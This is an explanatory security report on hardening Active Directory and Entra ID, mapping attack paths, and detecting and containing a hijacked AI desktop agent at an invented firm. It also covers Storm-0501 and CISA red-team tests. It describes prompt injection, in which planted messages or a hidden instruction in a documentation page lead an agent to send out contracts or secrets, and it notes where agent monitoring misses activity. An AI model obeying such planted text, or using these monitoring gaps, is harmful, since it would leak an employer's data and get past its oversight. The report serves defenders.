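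Separate identities seem worth having for agents that work in their own name, if someone checks their permissions. The case is weaker for a desktop agent that acts for an employee, because it still uses the employee's access. The firm does get a clearer record and a way to stop the agent, but it may have to pay for them. According to EntraDiff, conditional access for agents requires Microsoft's E7 plan, or an Agent 365 licence plus another eligible licence.

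Microsoft is adding ways to limit the harm from neglected accounts. One preview feature gives agents privileged access only for as long as they need it. Another, which administrators have to turn on, notifies an agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. This inactivity policy would suit most of the agents that employees try once and abandon, but Pellworth should exclude any agent it keeps for restoring servers after a disaster. Such an agent might do nothing for a year, and its sponsor could not turn it back on once it was disabled.

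## Correcting directory permissions and settings

If Pellworth reviews each account separately, it will miss some routes an intruder could take. The purchasing clerk can't access the servers but may be able to change a group whose members control an account with server access. Such an attack path can exist even if nobody at the firm has made an obvious mistake.

### How reasonable settings combine

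Security teams look for attack paths by drawing the directory as a graph. Each account, group and machine is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first gives some control over the second, for example through group membership or the right to reset a password. An attack path is a route along these arrows.

Before the firm makes any repairs, five of Pellworth's nodes might look like this:

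```
 Purchasing clerk        Warehouse supervisor
        |                         |
 can add members             is a member
        |                         |
        +---> Help-desk group <---+
                     |
            can reset password     <-- remove this
                     |
                     v
          Backup service account
                     |
             can read all data
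                     |
                     v
            Domain controllers
```

Each arrow has a sensible explanation. The clerk hires temporary help-desk staff through an agency, so somebody let the clerk add them to the group. The warehouse supervisor joined it to reset passwords on the night shift, when nobody from IT is at work. The help desk can reset the password of every account in one folder of the directory, and the administrator who created the backup account in 2019 happened to put it in that folder. The backup account has to read the domain controllers to copy them.

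Together these settings put the clerk, and any agent in the clerk's session, three steps from the whole domain's record. A list of the clerk's own permissions would not show this, because it would not include the domain controllers.

The best permission to remove is one that many attack paths share and nobody needs. Removing the clerk's right to add members would close one path but leave open those through the supervisor and everyone else on the help desk. Removing the help desk's right over the backup account would close all of them with almost no disruption, since the help desk has no reason to reset that account's password. Removing the backup account's access to the domain controllers would also close them all, but the firm would lose its backups.

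Removing one permission isn't always enough. Suppose the supervisor can also sign in to a domain controller because that machine also runs the warehouse's label printers. This creates a second path that doesn't go through the help-desk group. By Menger's theorem in graph theory, the smallest number of arrows a firm must remove to separate two nodes equals the largest number of paths between them that share no arrow. The supervisor's two paths share no arrow, so Pellworth would have to remove at least two permissions.

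Some companies are now putting AI agents in positions like the help-desk group. Semperis, which sells protection for directories, surveyed 1,100 IT and security professionals and found that 29% of organisations already used AI agents for security-related help-desk tickets, including password resets, and another 64% planned to within a year (Sivesind, 2026). An agent in Pellworth's help-desk group would start one step closer to the domain controllers than the clerk's agent, and it would read tickets that anyone in the firm could write.

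A graph shows what permissions allow, not what an intruder is likely to do. It also goes out of date, since an administrator who signs in to a laptop adds an arrow that may be gone the next day. The graph is still useful because a directory with thousands of entries has too many arrows for anyone to check by hand. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Detecting and Mitigating Active Directory Compromises* (2024) warns that intruders sometimes understand a directory better than the organisation that owns it. It recommends that organisations map their directories before an intruder does, and lists commercial and open-source tools.

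The agency and its five partners cover 17 techniques that intruders commonly use against Active Directory. They blame permissive default settings, complicated permissions, support for old protocols and a lack of diagnostic tools. Most of the fixes they recommend address six kinds of weakness.

### Excessive group rights

Groups accumulate rights over the years because people add them to solve immediate problems and then leave them in place, since removing them might break something. Guo (2025), in *Microsoft’s guidance to help mitigate critical threats to Active Directory Domain Services*, attributes excessive privileges to old setups and poor access control. The usual correction is to give each account only the rights its work requires and to grant administrator rights only for as long as a task takes.

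By default, any user can add up to ten computers to the domain, and each new computer joins a group called Domain Computers. If somebody has given that group extra rights, perhaps so that every laptop could reach an installation folder, any employee can obtain those rights by adding a computer. The agencies recommend reducing this limit to zero, so that only administrators can add computers. They also advise that Domain Computers have no right to change anything in the directory.

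The right to copy the directory's contents, including everyone's password hashes, needs particular care. Domain controllers use it to keep their records identical, and few other accounts need it. The agencies advise organisations to review every 12 months who holds it, and Guo advises removing it from any non-administrator account.

Some rights don't appear in any list of group members. When a firm moves an account from one domain to another, a field in its directory entry can preserve the account's old rights. Pellworth might have such accounts if it had ever bought a smaller wholesaler. The agencies recommend clearing the field after the move and checking weekly that it is still empty.

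### Weak service passwords

Group managed service accounts solve the password-guessing problem for software that supports them. For other software, the agencies recommend a unique, unpredictable password of at least 30 characters. They also recommend having as few of these accounts as possible and keeping them out of Domain Admins.

Some accounts are exempt from a check that Kerberos normally makes before it issues a ticket, usually because old software couldn't perform it. Anyone on the network, even without a domain account, can then collect material for guessing those accounts' passwords. Administrators should turn the check back on wherever the software allows it.

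Passwords left over from an old Windows feature are even easier to exploit. Administrators used the feature to send passwords to many machines through policy files that every user in the domain can read. Windows encrypted the passwords, but the key became public around 2012. Microsoft's 2014 patch stopped administrators from storing new passwords this way but left the existing ones in place, and the agencies report that many organisations never removed them.

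The agencies know of no effective way to detect someone searching those files, because computers read them constantly in normal use. So the only good remedy is to delete the passwords from the files and change any that still work. The agencies also recommend scanning the network at least monthly for other readable credentials. These scans matter more once employees have desktop agents, which are good at searching shared folders.

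Two accounts that exist in every domain need separate treatment. The built-in Administrator account effectively never locks after wrong passwords, so it needs a very long password and should be used only in emergencies. The KRBTGT account holds the key that protects Kerberos tickets, and anyone with that key can forge a ticket for any user. Guo recommends changing the KRBTGT password at least every 180 days, while the agencies recommend every 12 months or after a suspected intrusion. Administrators have to change it twice to cancel all the old tickets.

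### Certificates issued too freely

Many companies run Active Directory Certificate Services, which issues digital certificates to people and machines. Employees can sign in with some of these certificates instead of a password. A template sets who may request each kind of certificate, what it can be used for and whether someone has to approve the request.

A certificate template is dangerous when it combines four settings: ordinary users can request the certificate, it works for signing in, the requester can choose whose name goes on it, and nobody has to approve the request. Any employee can then obtain a certificate in an administrator's name. The certificate keeps working after the administrator changes their password, until it expires or somebody revokes it. Each setting has legitimate uses. For example, an administrator requesting a certificate for a web server has to supply the server's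 name.

The agencies recommend that templates for sign-in certificates not let requesters supply the name on the certificate. If a template has to allow this, a certificate manager should approve each request. Ordinary users should not have permission to edit templates, and the certificate server needs the same protection as a domain controller.

Microsoft's list of six main threats (Guo) omits certificate services, so a firm that relied only on that list could miss this weakness. It deserves early attention because a single misconfigured certificate template can give every employee, and therefore every employee's agent, a way to gain the highest privileges in the directory.

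### Unsafe delegation

Unconstrained delegation, the oldest form of Kerberos delegation, lets a server keep a copy of a connected user's ticket-granting ticket and use it to act on the user's behalf with any service in the domain. Like the "Allow All" grant at Vercel, it is convenient to set up but gives far more access than most applications need.

An intruder who controls a server with unconstrained delegation can act as anyone who has connected to it, including a domain administrator. The agencies recommend replacing unconstrained delegation with delegation limited to named services. Administrators should also mark powerful accounts so that no server can act for them, and add those accounts to the built-in Protected Users group, which has the same effect. These two changes are quick, so a firm can make them while still testing which applications depend on unconstrained delegation.

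The agencies also advise turning off the printing service on domain controllers, because intruders have misused it together with unconstrained delegation. Pellworth would first have to move its label printers off that service.

### Old sign-in protocols

Microsoft has spent 2026 retiring several old protocols, with uneven progress.

| Protocol | Position in December 2026 | What can keep it in use |
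|---|---|---|
| NTLMv1 | Removed from Windows 11 version 24H2, Windows Server 2025 and later versions | Older versions of Windows |
| Current NTLM | Deprecated since June 2024 but still on by default | Any application that needs it |
| RC4 encryption in Kerberos | Off by default since April, with the temporary way back removed in July | Explicit exceptions |

RC4 is an old cipher that makes it easier to guess a service account's password from a service ticket. Microsoft's *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4* (2026) sets out the timetable for restricting its use. From January, domain controllers could log warnings about accounts that still depended on RC4. In April, they began treating accounts as supporting only the stronger AES cipher unless a setting specified otherwise. Microsoft's *Enforcement phase for Kerberos RC4 protections begins* (2026) announced the last stage on 14 July,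 when that month's update removed the option to return to warnings alone.

Exceptions that allow RC4 need checking, because an administrator whose network scanner stopped working in April may have allowed it again to fix the scanner. An exception for one account leaves only that account exposed, but Microsoft warns that one set on the domain controllers leaves every account in the domain vulnerable. The web edition of the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance now also recommends AES for service accounts, which the 2024 document did not. AES makes each guess slower, but it won't protect a password that can be guessed in a few thousand tries.

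October's block on leftover NTLMv1 credentials can affect older Wi-Fi and VPN connections. Microsoft still allows an exception, which it describes as a temporary measure for firms that can't replace those connections immediately.

The current version of NTLM will take much longer to disappear. It doesn't support a second sign-in factor, so an intruder already inside the network can use it to test passwords without being asked for one. The agencies recommend disabling NTLM where possible and otherwise turning on protections that make it harder to intercept and reuse a sign-in. The Windows Server release that will turn NTLM off by default may not arrive until 2027 or 2028, according to DeMichillie (2026), an independent analyst. Many firms will keep their existing servers for years after that.

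Pellworth can already use Windows' improved auditing to find which programs depend on NTLM. Microsoft scheduled replacements for some common uses of NTLM, including sign-ins by local accounts, for the second half of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets a path to switch off NTLM across Windows*.

### Synchronisation with the cloud

A program called Microsoft Entra Connect links Pellworth's two directories by copying accounts from Active Directory to Entra ID. In its most common configuration, it also synchronises password hashes, so a password changed locally soon changes in the cloud.

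To do this, the program needs one account that can read every password hash in Active Directory and another that can create users and set passwords in the cloud. Anyone who controls the server it runs on can misuse both accounts. The agencies put that server in Tier 0 with the domain controllers, though firms may treat it as ordinary infrastructure.

They make three main recommendations besides protecting the server. Firms should not synchronise powerful accounts, and should give administrators separate accounts for the local directory and the cloud. Every powerful cloud account should require a second factor. Administrators should also turn off the matching features that can let a local account take over an existing cloud account, which firms rarely need after the first synchronisation.

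### How Storm-0501 reached the cloud

Storm-0501 is Microsoft's name for a criminal group that used ransomware against American school districts in 2021. Microsoft's *Storm-0501’s evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (2025) describes the group's intrusion into a large company whose subsidiaries each had their own Active Directory domain. The company synchronised these domains with several Entra tenants. Microsoft mentions no AI agent, and its account begins when the intruders already had administrator control of a domain, but what happened next is useful here.

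In the first tenant, the intruders tried to sign in as several privileged users, apparently with the right passwords, but conditional access rules and multifactor authentication stopped them.

They then used the links between the company's domains to reach a second synchronisation server, which served a different tenant. The agencies warn that these links are not a security boundary, even when they are meant to be one-way.

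The second tenant had one badly protected account, which belonged to software rather than a person and held the Global Administrator role. It was synced from the local directory, so anyone who controlled that directory could change the account's password in the cloud. Nobody had registered a second factor for it, so Entra ID prompted the intruders to register one when they signed in. They could then satisfy the rule that had stopped them in the first tenant.

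Another rule delayed the intruders by allowing sign-ins to the tenant's main administrative website only from machines registered in both directories. Their attempts from several company machines failed before they found a server that qualified. They then had full control of the tenant, and they copied the company's data, deleted much of it along with backups, and demanded a ransom over Microsoft Teams.

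The intruders could not delete some of the data at first because the company had locked it or put it in storage that blocks changes. They used their new privileges to remove many of these protections. They tried to encrypt the data that was still protected and delete the key, but Azure keeps deleted keys for 90 days by default, so the owner can recover them.

Microsoft identified several missing controls:

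- Global Administrators should have cloud-only accounts with no tie to Active Directory.
- Every privileged user should already have a second factor registered.
- Security monitoring should cover every machine. Only one of the compromised domains had much of it, and the first synchronisation server had none.
- A conditional access rule should limit the synchronisation account to trusted network addresses, and a security chip should protect the credentials on its server.

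Microsoft sells the monitoring software it recommends, but the first two controls need no new security product and probably mattered most. The two tenants can be roughly compared because the same intruders had similar control of the local directory in each. They got into only the tenant where one privileged account lacked a second factor. The tenants may have differed in other ways, though, and a group this persistent might have found another way in even if that account had been protected.

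Microsoft has also restricted what the synchronisation account's role can do in Entra ID. This helps even firms that never read the report, but it would not protect a Global Administrator account whose password comes from the local directory.

### An order of repair

The agencies arrange their 17 techniques in the order intruders typically use them, and Guo's list also follows the course of an intrusion, so neither list ranks repairs by priority. A firm with a small IT staff should first install security updates on its domain controllers. Guo cites figures from Verizon's 2025 breach report in which known, unpatched flaws accounted for about a fifth of breaches. The next repairs should probably be those that close paths open to many people and are unlikely to break anything.

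For Pellworth, the order might be:

1. **Weaknesses open to every employee.** These are the certificate templates, the passwords in old policy files and the right to add computers. Any of the 400 agents could make use of them, and most of the corrections take hours.
2. **The link to the cloud.** The firm should create cloud-only administrator accounts, register a second factor for each and restrict access to the synchronisation server. This involves only a few accounts, and it could keep the loss of the local directory from becoming the loss of everything.
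3. **Permissions that many paths share.** The help desk's right over the backup account is one. This needs a graph, and somebody has to ask people which permissions they still use. Microsoft's security software has a "chokepoint" view that shows which nodes appear in several paths.
4. **Service accounts and delegation.** These repairs can stop software from working, so each one needs a test. The firm should start with the accounts and servers closest to the domain controllers.
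5. **NTLM.** Removing it will take longest because so many old programs may depend on it. Auditing is harmless and should start on the first day.

If the firm already knows of a synchronised Global Administrator account with no second factor, it should fix that before anything else on the list.

Securing privileged access through tiering can take a small firm months, and a firm that waited for the complete design would leave a dangerous certificate template in place. The agencies would probably object that this order puts off tiering, their top priority, but the second and third steps are parts of it.

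Pellworth should redraw the graph after each step and then at regular intervals, because people will keep granting new permissions for good reasons. It should measure progress by how many ordinary accounts still have a path to a domain controller, rather than by how many paths remain. Closing nine of the clerk's ten paths would look like good progress, but an intruder who hijacked the clerk's agent could still use the tenth.

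## Detecting a hijacked agent and cutting off its access

Pellworth will probably never close every path in its directory, so it also needs to detect a hijacked agent and stop it. Detecting one is harder than stopping it, because an agent like the purchasing clerk's can do damage without breaking any sign-in rule.

### Why misuse looks like ordinary work

Security software mostly looks for things an account shouldn't do or has never done before, and a hijacked agent may do neither. Speed doesn't reveal a hijacking either, because an agent summarising last year's supplier contracts has a good reason to open 300 files in a minute, even though a person doing so would stand out.

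Applications often can't tell whether a user or an agent is acting. Token Security, which sells identity security for AI agents, encountered this problem when it built Rehearsal, a browser agent that works inside the company's own product. Its article in The Hacker News, *We Built An Agent That Broke All of Our Security Rules* (2026), explains that the server can't distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's because a session cookie doesn't identify who is controlling the session.

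Token could fix this for Rehearsal because it controls both the agent and the application. The application detects when Rehearsal is in control, records each action, including blocked ones, and prevents it from saving anything without the user's approval. These controls don't exist for an outside agent working in someone else's customer database.

Parts of a more general solution exist. Chrome tags the pages its agent visits in the user's history. A draft internet standard called Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign its requests, so a website can verify which agent sent them, but not which person the agent works for. Token found no documented way for Chrome or Microsoft's Edge to tell the application that an agent is controlling the browser. Until that changes, a company has to look for most of the evidence on its own laptops and in its identity provider.

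### Records that separate the agent from the employee

Suppose Pellworth's mail log shows that the clerk's account sent the contracts at 10:42. The log can't settle whether the clerk or the agent sent them, so the investigator has to compare it with other records:

- **The laptop's process records.** These can show which program was active at 10:42, and the Windows tags for agent processes help if the agent supports them. Microsoft's security software, Defender, also keeps an inventory that links each agent it discovers to a device, a user account and a process, according to Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026). Investigators can search this alongside mail and sign-in data.
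- **The agent's activity history.** On some outside agent platforms, Agent 365 can show what users asked an agent to do, which tools it called and whether it succeeded, as Microsoft describes. For a desktop agent, the investigator may need the history that the agent or its supplier keeps.
- **Sign-in logs.** These separate the two only if the agent has its own identity.
- **The clerk's memory.** Asking whether the clerk sent the contracts takes a minute and may save an afternoon.

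Even a perfect match shows only that the agent acted, and the clerk might have asked it to send the contracts. To show that the agent was hijacked, the investigator needs the text it read before it acted, so the firm should save a copy of the suspicious message before removing it from anyone's mailbox.

The records also have to go back far enough. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) announced a preview that keeps 90 days of Defender data, which would cover most quick intrusions but not a slow one. In the Drift case, the intruders first entered Salesloft's GitHub account in March. A 90-day record examined on 20 August would have started on 22 May, too late to include that entry.

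### Signs worth an alert

For agents with their own identities, Microsoft lists warning signs such as access to unfamiliar resources, a sudden rise in sign-ins, failed attempts to reach resources the agent isn't allowed to open, and a user behind the agent who already looks compromised. Entra combines these into a low, medium or high risk level. Datadog found in July that the agent detections were offline, so Pellworth should check that they work in its own tenant before relying on them.

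Detecting a hijacked desktop agent under the clerk's account requires comparing its actions with its task. An agent updating an order sheet has no obvious reason to look up the directory's administrators, sign in to six servers or email an address the firm has never dealt with. The email is more suspicious if the agent has just read a message from that address.

Any one sign will produce many false alarms. Suppose Pellworth's 400 agents each take 200 actions a day, or 80,000 altogether. A rule that flags one harmless action in 1,000 would produce 80 false alerts a day. If a real hijacking happened once a month, staff would have to read almost 1,700 false alerts for each real one and would soon stop reading them carefully.

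Requiring two signs together greatly reduces false alerts. If each sign appears by chance in one action in 1,000, and the two are independent, both appear together in one action in a million. Pellworth would then get a false alert about every 12 working days. Real signs are seldom independent (a new supplier brings both a new address and new files), so false alerts would be more frequent than that. The stricter rule would also miss an attack that showed only one sign.

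The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend putting canary objects in the directory. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use these entries, so almost any attempt to use one deserves attention. They would catch an agent exploring the directory but not one that stayed in the clerk's mailbox.

### What Microsoft's products offered by December 2026

Microsoft released or announced several controls for agents this autumn, and their release stages differ.

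| Control | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Defender's discovery of agents on laptops | Generally available on Windows and macOS |
| Defender's runtime protection | Generally available on Windows |
| Intune's policy against unapproved agents | Public preview |
| Agent 365's continuously updated risk rating | Preview |
| Conditional access rules for agents' user accounts | Preview |
| Restricting a risky agent while its employee keeps working | Announced in November, with no stage given |

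Discovery covers more than 50 agents and connector programs, including Claude Desktop, ChatGPT Desktop, GitHub Copilot and OpenClaw. It also lists the connectors configured for each agent, which would help Pellworth find every laptop with a particular malicious connector. It works only on laptops enrolled in Defender.

#### Refusing devices with unapproved agents

Microsoft (2026) announced that Intune can mark a Windows laptop as noncompliant if it has an agent that the employer has prohibited. A conditional access rule can then block the laptop from company data until the employee removes the agent.

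KBY Technologies' *Intune Software Compliance Policy for AI Agents* (2026) describes significant gaps in the preview version of the policy. The preview can't select editor extensions, standalone programs or packages that developers install from the command line, so it suits office applications much better than coding agents. It also relies on an application inventory that administrators have to turn on, and covers only laptops that meet certain enrolment conditions.

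The block applies to the whole laptop, even when the prohibited agent isn't running. A clerk who installed one out of curiosity could lose email, files and Teams without understanding why. Before enforcing the policy, KBY Technologies recommends trying it on a small group and recording whom it would have blocked.

This policy reduces the number of agents that the firm has to watch. It does nothing about an approved agent that somebody hijacks.

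#### Checking an agent while it works

Runtime protection targets the hijacking itself. Microsoft says Defender inspects the user's prompt, each tool call before the agent makes it, and each response a tool returns. In Microsoft's example, a coding agent fetches a documentation page containing a hidden instruction to send a file of secrets to an outside address. Defender finds the instruction in the tool's response and stops the agent before any data leaves the laptop.

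The protection is off by default, and administrators can turn it on in one of two modes. Audit mode raises an alert but lets the action continue, while block mode stops the action and notifies the employee. *Securing AI Agents With Runtime Protection Using Microsoft Defender And Intune* (Nair, 2026) repeats Microsoft's advice to start with audit mode on a few test devices. That is a sensible way to find false alarms, but a firm that stays in audit mode will only learn about the theft of its contracts afterwards.

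The feature was still in preview on 29 October. By 18 November, Burgerhout found it listed as generally available on Windows for Defender for Endpoint Plan 2 customers. Its coverage had grown from two coding agents in an early preview to a list that included Claude Desktop, the GitHub Copilot app and some editor extensions. For OpenClaw, ChatGPT Desktop and a few others, Defender inspects network traffic instead of using checkpoints built into the agent.

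Microsoft says the inspection happens only at particular moments. A malicious connector could therefore read the clerk's files on its own without triggering an inspection, and the firm would have to rely on Defender's ordinary malware detection to catch it.

Microsoft's description gives no figure for how many attacks the protection misses or how much harmless text it flags. Nair and Burgerhout describe its settings and release stage but report no tests of it. It is unclear whether an outside laboratory has measured it. Pellworth could try the protection by sending its test devices messages with harmless planted instructions, though passing a few such tests would be weak evidence that it can stop a skilled attacker.

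#### Refusing a risky agent

Microsoft warns that Entra can rate an agent as high risk and still issue it tokens, unless a conditional access rule blocks it. Microsoft supplies a ready-made rule for high-risk agent identities, and Pellworth should check that it is turned on. Medium-risk agents need a rule that the firm writes itself, and agents' user accounts need a separate rule.

Microsoft offers only blocking for an agent that acts under its own identity, so a false alarm stops the agent's work until someone clears the alarm.

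The most useful feature announced for desktop agents is the ability to restrict a risky agent without affecting the employee who uses it, though it was announced without a release stage. It should make administrators much more willing to act on a doubtful alert, since after a mistake the employee would lose an assistant for an hour rather than a morning's work. For this to work, Entra must be able to tell the agent's requests from the employee's. If both use the same tokens, the firm has to cut off both.

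### The order of response

Once Pellworth has good reason to believe the clerk's agent has been hijacked, it should isolate the machine, suspend the agent, revoke sessions and grants, replace exposed secrets, look for new accounts and permissions, and then restore what the intruder damaged. The order matters because an intruder who still has access can undo the later steps.

**Isolate the machine.** Defender can cut off almost all of a laptop's network connections while keeping its own, so investigators can still examine it. They should leave the laptop running, since turning it off erases evidence in memory. Defender can also keep Outlook and Teams connected during isolation, but Pellworth shouldn't use that option here because a hijacked agent could keep sending mail. If the firm revoked the clerk's sessions before isolating the laptop, the clerk would probably sign in again on it and give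 the intruder fresh tokens.

**Suspending the agent.** Isolating a laptop doesn't stop an agent that runs on its supplier's servers. A Cowork cloud session could keep using the clerk's mailbox through its connector, and a scheduled task could start again that night. The firm has to stop both at the supplier, and should do so before dealing with the laptop if it knows from the start that the hijacked agent runs in the cloud.

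If a hijacked agent has its own identity in Entra, administrators can confirm that it is compromised or disable it. According to Microsoft, confirming the compromise raises the agent's risk to high, which triggers any rule that blocks high-risk agents, while disabling the agent prevents all its sign-ins. Disabling is safer because it doesn't depend on such a rule. It also keeps the agent's record for the investigation, as Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* notes, whereas deleting the identity could remove evidence.

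**The firm has to revoke both sessions and grants.** Revoking the clerk's sessions leaves the clerk's consent to each application in place, and the application can use that consent to get new tokens later. The firm also has to revoke both at Google, Slack or any other provider that issued tokens.

**Replacing exposed secrets.** Pellworth should replace every password and key that the agent could have read, even if there is no evidence that anyone copied it. On the clerk's laptop this includes the local administrator password, and in shared folders it might include the password of an old service account. If Pellworth misses one, the intruder has a way back in that doesn't involve the clerk. Pellworth should isolate the laptop before replacing any secrets, because otherwise the intruder may be able to read the new ones.

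**Looking for new accounts and permissions.** The first four steps remove access that the intruder took from others, but the intruder may also have created new access, as in the 2024 intrusion at Microsoft. This can be easy to overlook. For example, the second factor that Storm-0501 registered on an administrator account would probably have looked like an improvement to anyone who checked. Pellworth should check for new applications, group members, sign-in factors and mail-forwarding rules, and for any credential added to an agent blueprint.

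Defenders can restore important directory entries from Entra's daily backups, which the standard plan keeps for seven days. If the intruder arrived ten days ago, all of those backups could include the intruder's changes. Microsoft (2026) announced a preview of a paid plan that keeps backups for 30 days, and a preview of a feature that prevents chosen entries from being permanently deleted for seven days after someone first deletes them.

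Before turning the clerk's agent back on, the firm has to remove the planted message from every mailbox, including the clerk's. Otherwise, the restored agent may read the message and obey it again, or one of the other 399 agents may do so first.

### How long access lasts after an alert

Microsoft's continuous access evaluation lets services reject an access token before it expires. When an administrator disables an account or revokes its sessions, Entra notifies services such as Exchange and SharePoint, which then refuse the account's old tokens. This can take up to 15 minutes. Because services can refuse these tokens early, Entra makes them last longer, up to 28 hours. Both the service and the application have to support the feature, and an agent's connector may not.

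In the timeline below, the times of the attack and response are invented, but the delays and lifetimes are Microsoft's documented defaults. An outsider uses a malicious connector to copy the clerk's tokens and Kerberos tickets to another computer. Pellworth has not turned on Token Protection.

| Time | Event at Pellworth |
|---|---|
| 08:30 | The clerk signs in |
| 09:00 | The connector copies the clerk's tokens and tickets |
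| 09:10 | Defender raises an alert |
| 09:40 | An administrator reads it and isolates the laptop |
| 09:50 | The administrator suspends the agent and revokes the clerk's sessions and grants |
| 10:05 | Services with continuous access evaluation refuse the copied tokens by now |
| 10:50 | The last ordinary one-hour access token expires at about this time |
| 18:30 | The copied Kerberos tickets expire |

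The outsider's total time in a cloud service includes 40 minutes before somebody reads the alert, 10 minutes before that person acts, and the time the tokens keep working afterwards. With continuous access evaluation, the tokens keep working for 15 minutes, so the total is 65 minutes. Without it, they could keep working for 60 minutes, because the outsider could have renewed an access token just before 09:50, and the total is 110 minutes. The feature cuts the total by 45 minutes, or about 41%.

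Now suppose nobody notices the attack until a supplier complains three days later. The outsider then has access for 72 hours 25 minutes with continuous access evaluation and 73 hours 10 minutes without it. The 45 minutes saved is only about 1% of the total, so faster revocation mainly helps firms that already detect attacks quickly. Pellworth would gain more by having someone read the 09:10 alert at 09:15, which costs nothing in licences but requires someone on duty.

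The longer token life can be a disadvantage if the response is incomplete. If the administrator removes the agent from the laptop but doesn't revoke the clerk's sessions, Entra has no event to send. A 28-hour token issued at 09:00 could then work until 13:00 the next day, and the copied refresh token could still be used to get new ones after that. Changing a conditional access rule or a group's membership is also a poor substitute for revoking sessions, because the change can take up to a day to reach every service.

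The Kerberos tickets last longest because Pellworth's own domain controllers issued them, so revoking cloud sessions doesn't affect them. Disabling the clerk's account in Active Directory stops the outsider from getting new tickets, but a file server will still accept any valid service ticket the outsider already has. Isolating the laptop solves this only if the outsider has no other machine inside the network. If the firm isn't sure of that, it should block the clerk's account on the file servers.

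The administrator should also disable the account separately in each directory. The program that synchronises the directories normally runs every 30 minutes, so an account disabled only in Active Directory at 09:50 might keep working in the cloud until 10:20. A capable agent needs only a few hours to map a directory, so 30 minutes of extra access is a long time.

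## What government red teams found when they tested networks

In Pellworth's invented timeline, somebody reads the alert after half an hour. Tests by CISA suggest that many real organisations would be slower. Its red teams break into networks with permission, and four advisories since February 2023 cover tests at five organisations. The teams gained control of a directory at all five, and security staff at three never detected the intrusion.

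### How a red-team exercise works

A red team imitates an intruder so that an organisation can see how its staff and systems would respond to a real one. The organisation's leaders normally agree to the exercise and tell only a few employees, whom CISA calls trusted agents. These agents choose the targets and, if a colleague reports something suspicious, can check whether it came from the test.

CISA tests companies and local bodies only at their request, but it can legally test federal civilian agencies without notice or permission. In a typical exercise, the team first tries to stay hidden while it works towards sensitive systems, then deliberately makes itself conspicuous to see whether anyone reacts.

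A successful intrusion proves that at least one route through the network existed, but a failed one doesn't prove there were none, because the team may have missed a route or run out of time. An exercise also reveals little about controls the team had no reason to test. If the team gets in through an insecure certificate template, for example, it may never try the service account passwords, and the exercise won't show whether they were strong.

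### Three intrusions that the security staff missed

CISA's red team spent three months of 2022 testing a large critical infrastructure organisation with sites across the United States (CISA, 2023). The team started outside the network and sent phishing emails to seven employees, two of whom gave it access to their workstations. It then reached a domain controller because some ordinary accounts had administrator rights over important servers and 52 machines had unconstrained delegation turned on.

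The team reached workstations connected to two sensitive business systems but did not get into either system. A prompt for a second sign-in factor blocked one attempt, and the covert phase of the test ended before the team could try its plan for the other system.

The organisation was fairly well defended. The team found nothing easy to exploit among more than three million internet addresses and couldn't crack any of 610 service account passwords. Even so, nobody noticed the team during the hidden stage. Afterwards, the team staged 13 conspicuous events, such as creating a new domain administrator and sending a gigabyte of mock data out of the network. Ten drew no reported reaction. In the other three, defenders isolated a machine that was collecting directory information, antivirus software deleted a known malicious file, and four employees reported simulated ransomware.

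The exercise CISA published in July 2024 was the one run without notice. It took place at a large federal agency in 2023 and lasted about eight months, and the team spent the last three working with the agency's staff. The team got in through an unpatched web server and through an employee who fell for a phishing email. The server gave the team access to a group of machines running Solaris, an older operating system, but the team had no credentials to move from there into the Windows network.

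The team got much further through the phished workstation, gaining control of the agency's domain and its parent domain and eventually reaching a machine at a partner organisation. A former employee had left a file of privileged passwords on an open file share, and two of the accounts had passwords more than eight years old.

The agency's identity management system slowed the team by blocking the usual ways of reusing stolen hashes and tickets, but it covered only enrolled accounts, and the team found some that weren't enrolled. Endpoint monitoring, which watches individual machines for malicious activity, quarantined several of the team's tools, but staff did not always review its alerts. A fault in another tool produced 8 GB of network traffic in one afternoon, which the monitoring systems did not flag as unusual. Some system administrators investigated strange behaviour for weeks, but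 the security team didn't know about it. CISA told the agency about the operation after five months.

The third case comes from an August 2026 advisory about two organisations that CISA tested at the same time with similar methods. According to *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026), the team got into Organisation A, which provides government services, through a web application that still had its default password, then gained access to four workstations by phishing. A misconfigured certificate template let an ordinary user obtain an administrator's certificate. The team reached every business system it had targeted, as well as the organisation's cloud services.

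The team also read the security staff's email to find out whether anyone had noticed the intrusion. The alerts had arrived among thousands of false ones, which often had higher severity ratings. Staff looked at some of the genuine alerts but couldn't work out who owned the machine or what it was for, and marked them as false alarms. Organisation A had several security teams with different monitoring products, and none could see what the others saw.

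### Two intrusions that defenders noticed

CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (November 2024) describes a red team test of about three months that another critical infrastructure organisation had requested. The team's phishing failed because a security product it didn't know about blocked the malicious files. The team instead got in through a backdoor that an outside tester had probably left on a web server during an earlier, authorised search for flaws. Security staff had warned about the server's outdated software, but management had accepted the risk.

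About two weeks later, the team had taken over a domain controller. The main weaknesses were readable passwords and unprotected keys in shared storage, a weak barrier between the outer and internal networks, and unconstrained delegation on 42 machines. The team reached some of the sensitive business systems but found no route to the network containing the industrial equipment.

CISA helped the defenders by telling them about the flaw in the web server soon after exploiting it. They took the site off the internet but left the server running, and declared an incident a week later. Over the next several weeks they removed the red team from all but four machines, and the team had to spend much of its time regaining access. One useful clue was that someone was using an administrator's key at unusual times and for unusual lengths of time.

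Nearly all of the defenders' success was on Linux machines. CISA found that they missed the red team's activity in the Windows network, including its misuse of Kerberos. To remove the team from one critical server, the defenders would have had to interrupt hundreds of systems. It is unclear whether they would have removed the team completely, because the team and the trusted agents eventually asked them to stop blocking access so that the exercise could continue.

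Organisation B, a water utility, responded fastest. Three employees clicked a malicious link, and security staff isolated their machines in 2, 10 and 20 minutes (Starks, 2026, *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated*). The trusted agents then had to give the red team a machine inside the network, an arrangement called assumed breach, so it could test the remaining defences.

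From that machine, the team took over the whole domain using a password in a readable file and a service account with excessive rights. It could also read every employee's cloud mailbox. When the team reached a machine on the path to the water-control network, restrictions on outgoing connections stopped its software from working, and the security staff isolated that machine too.

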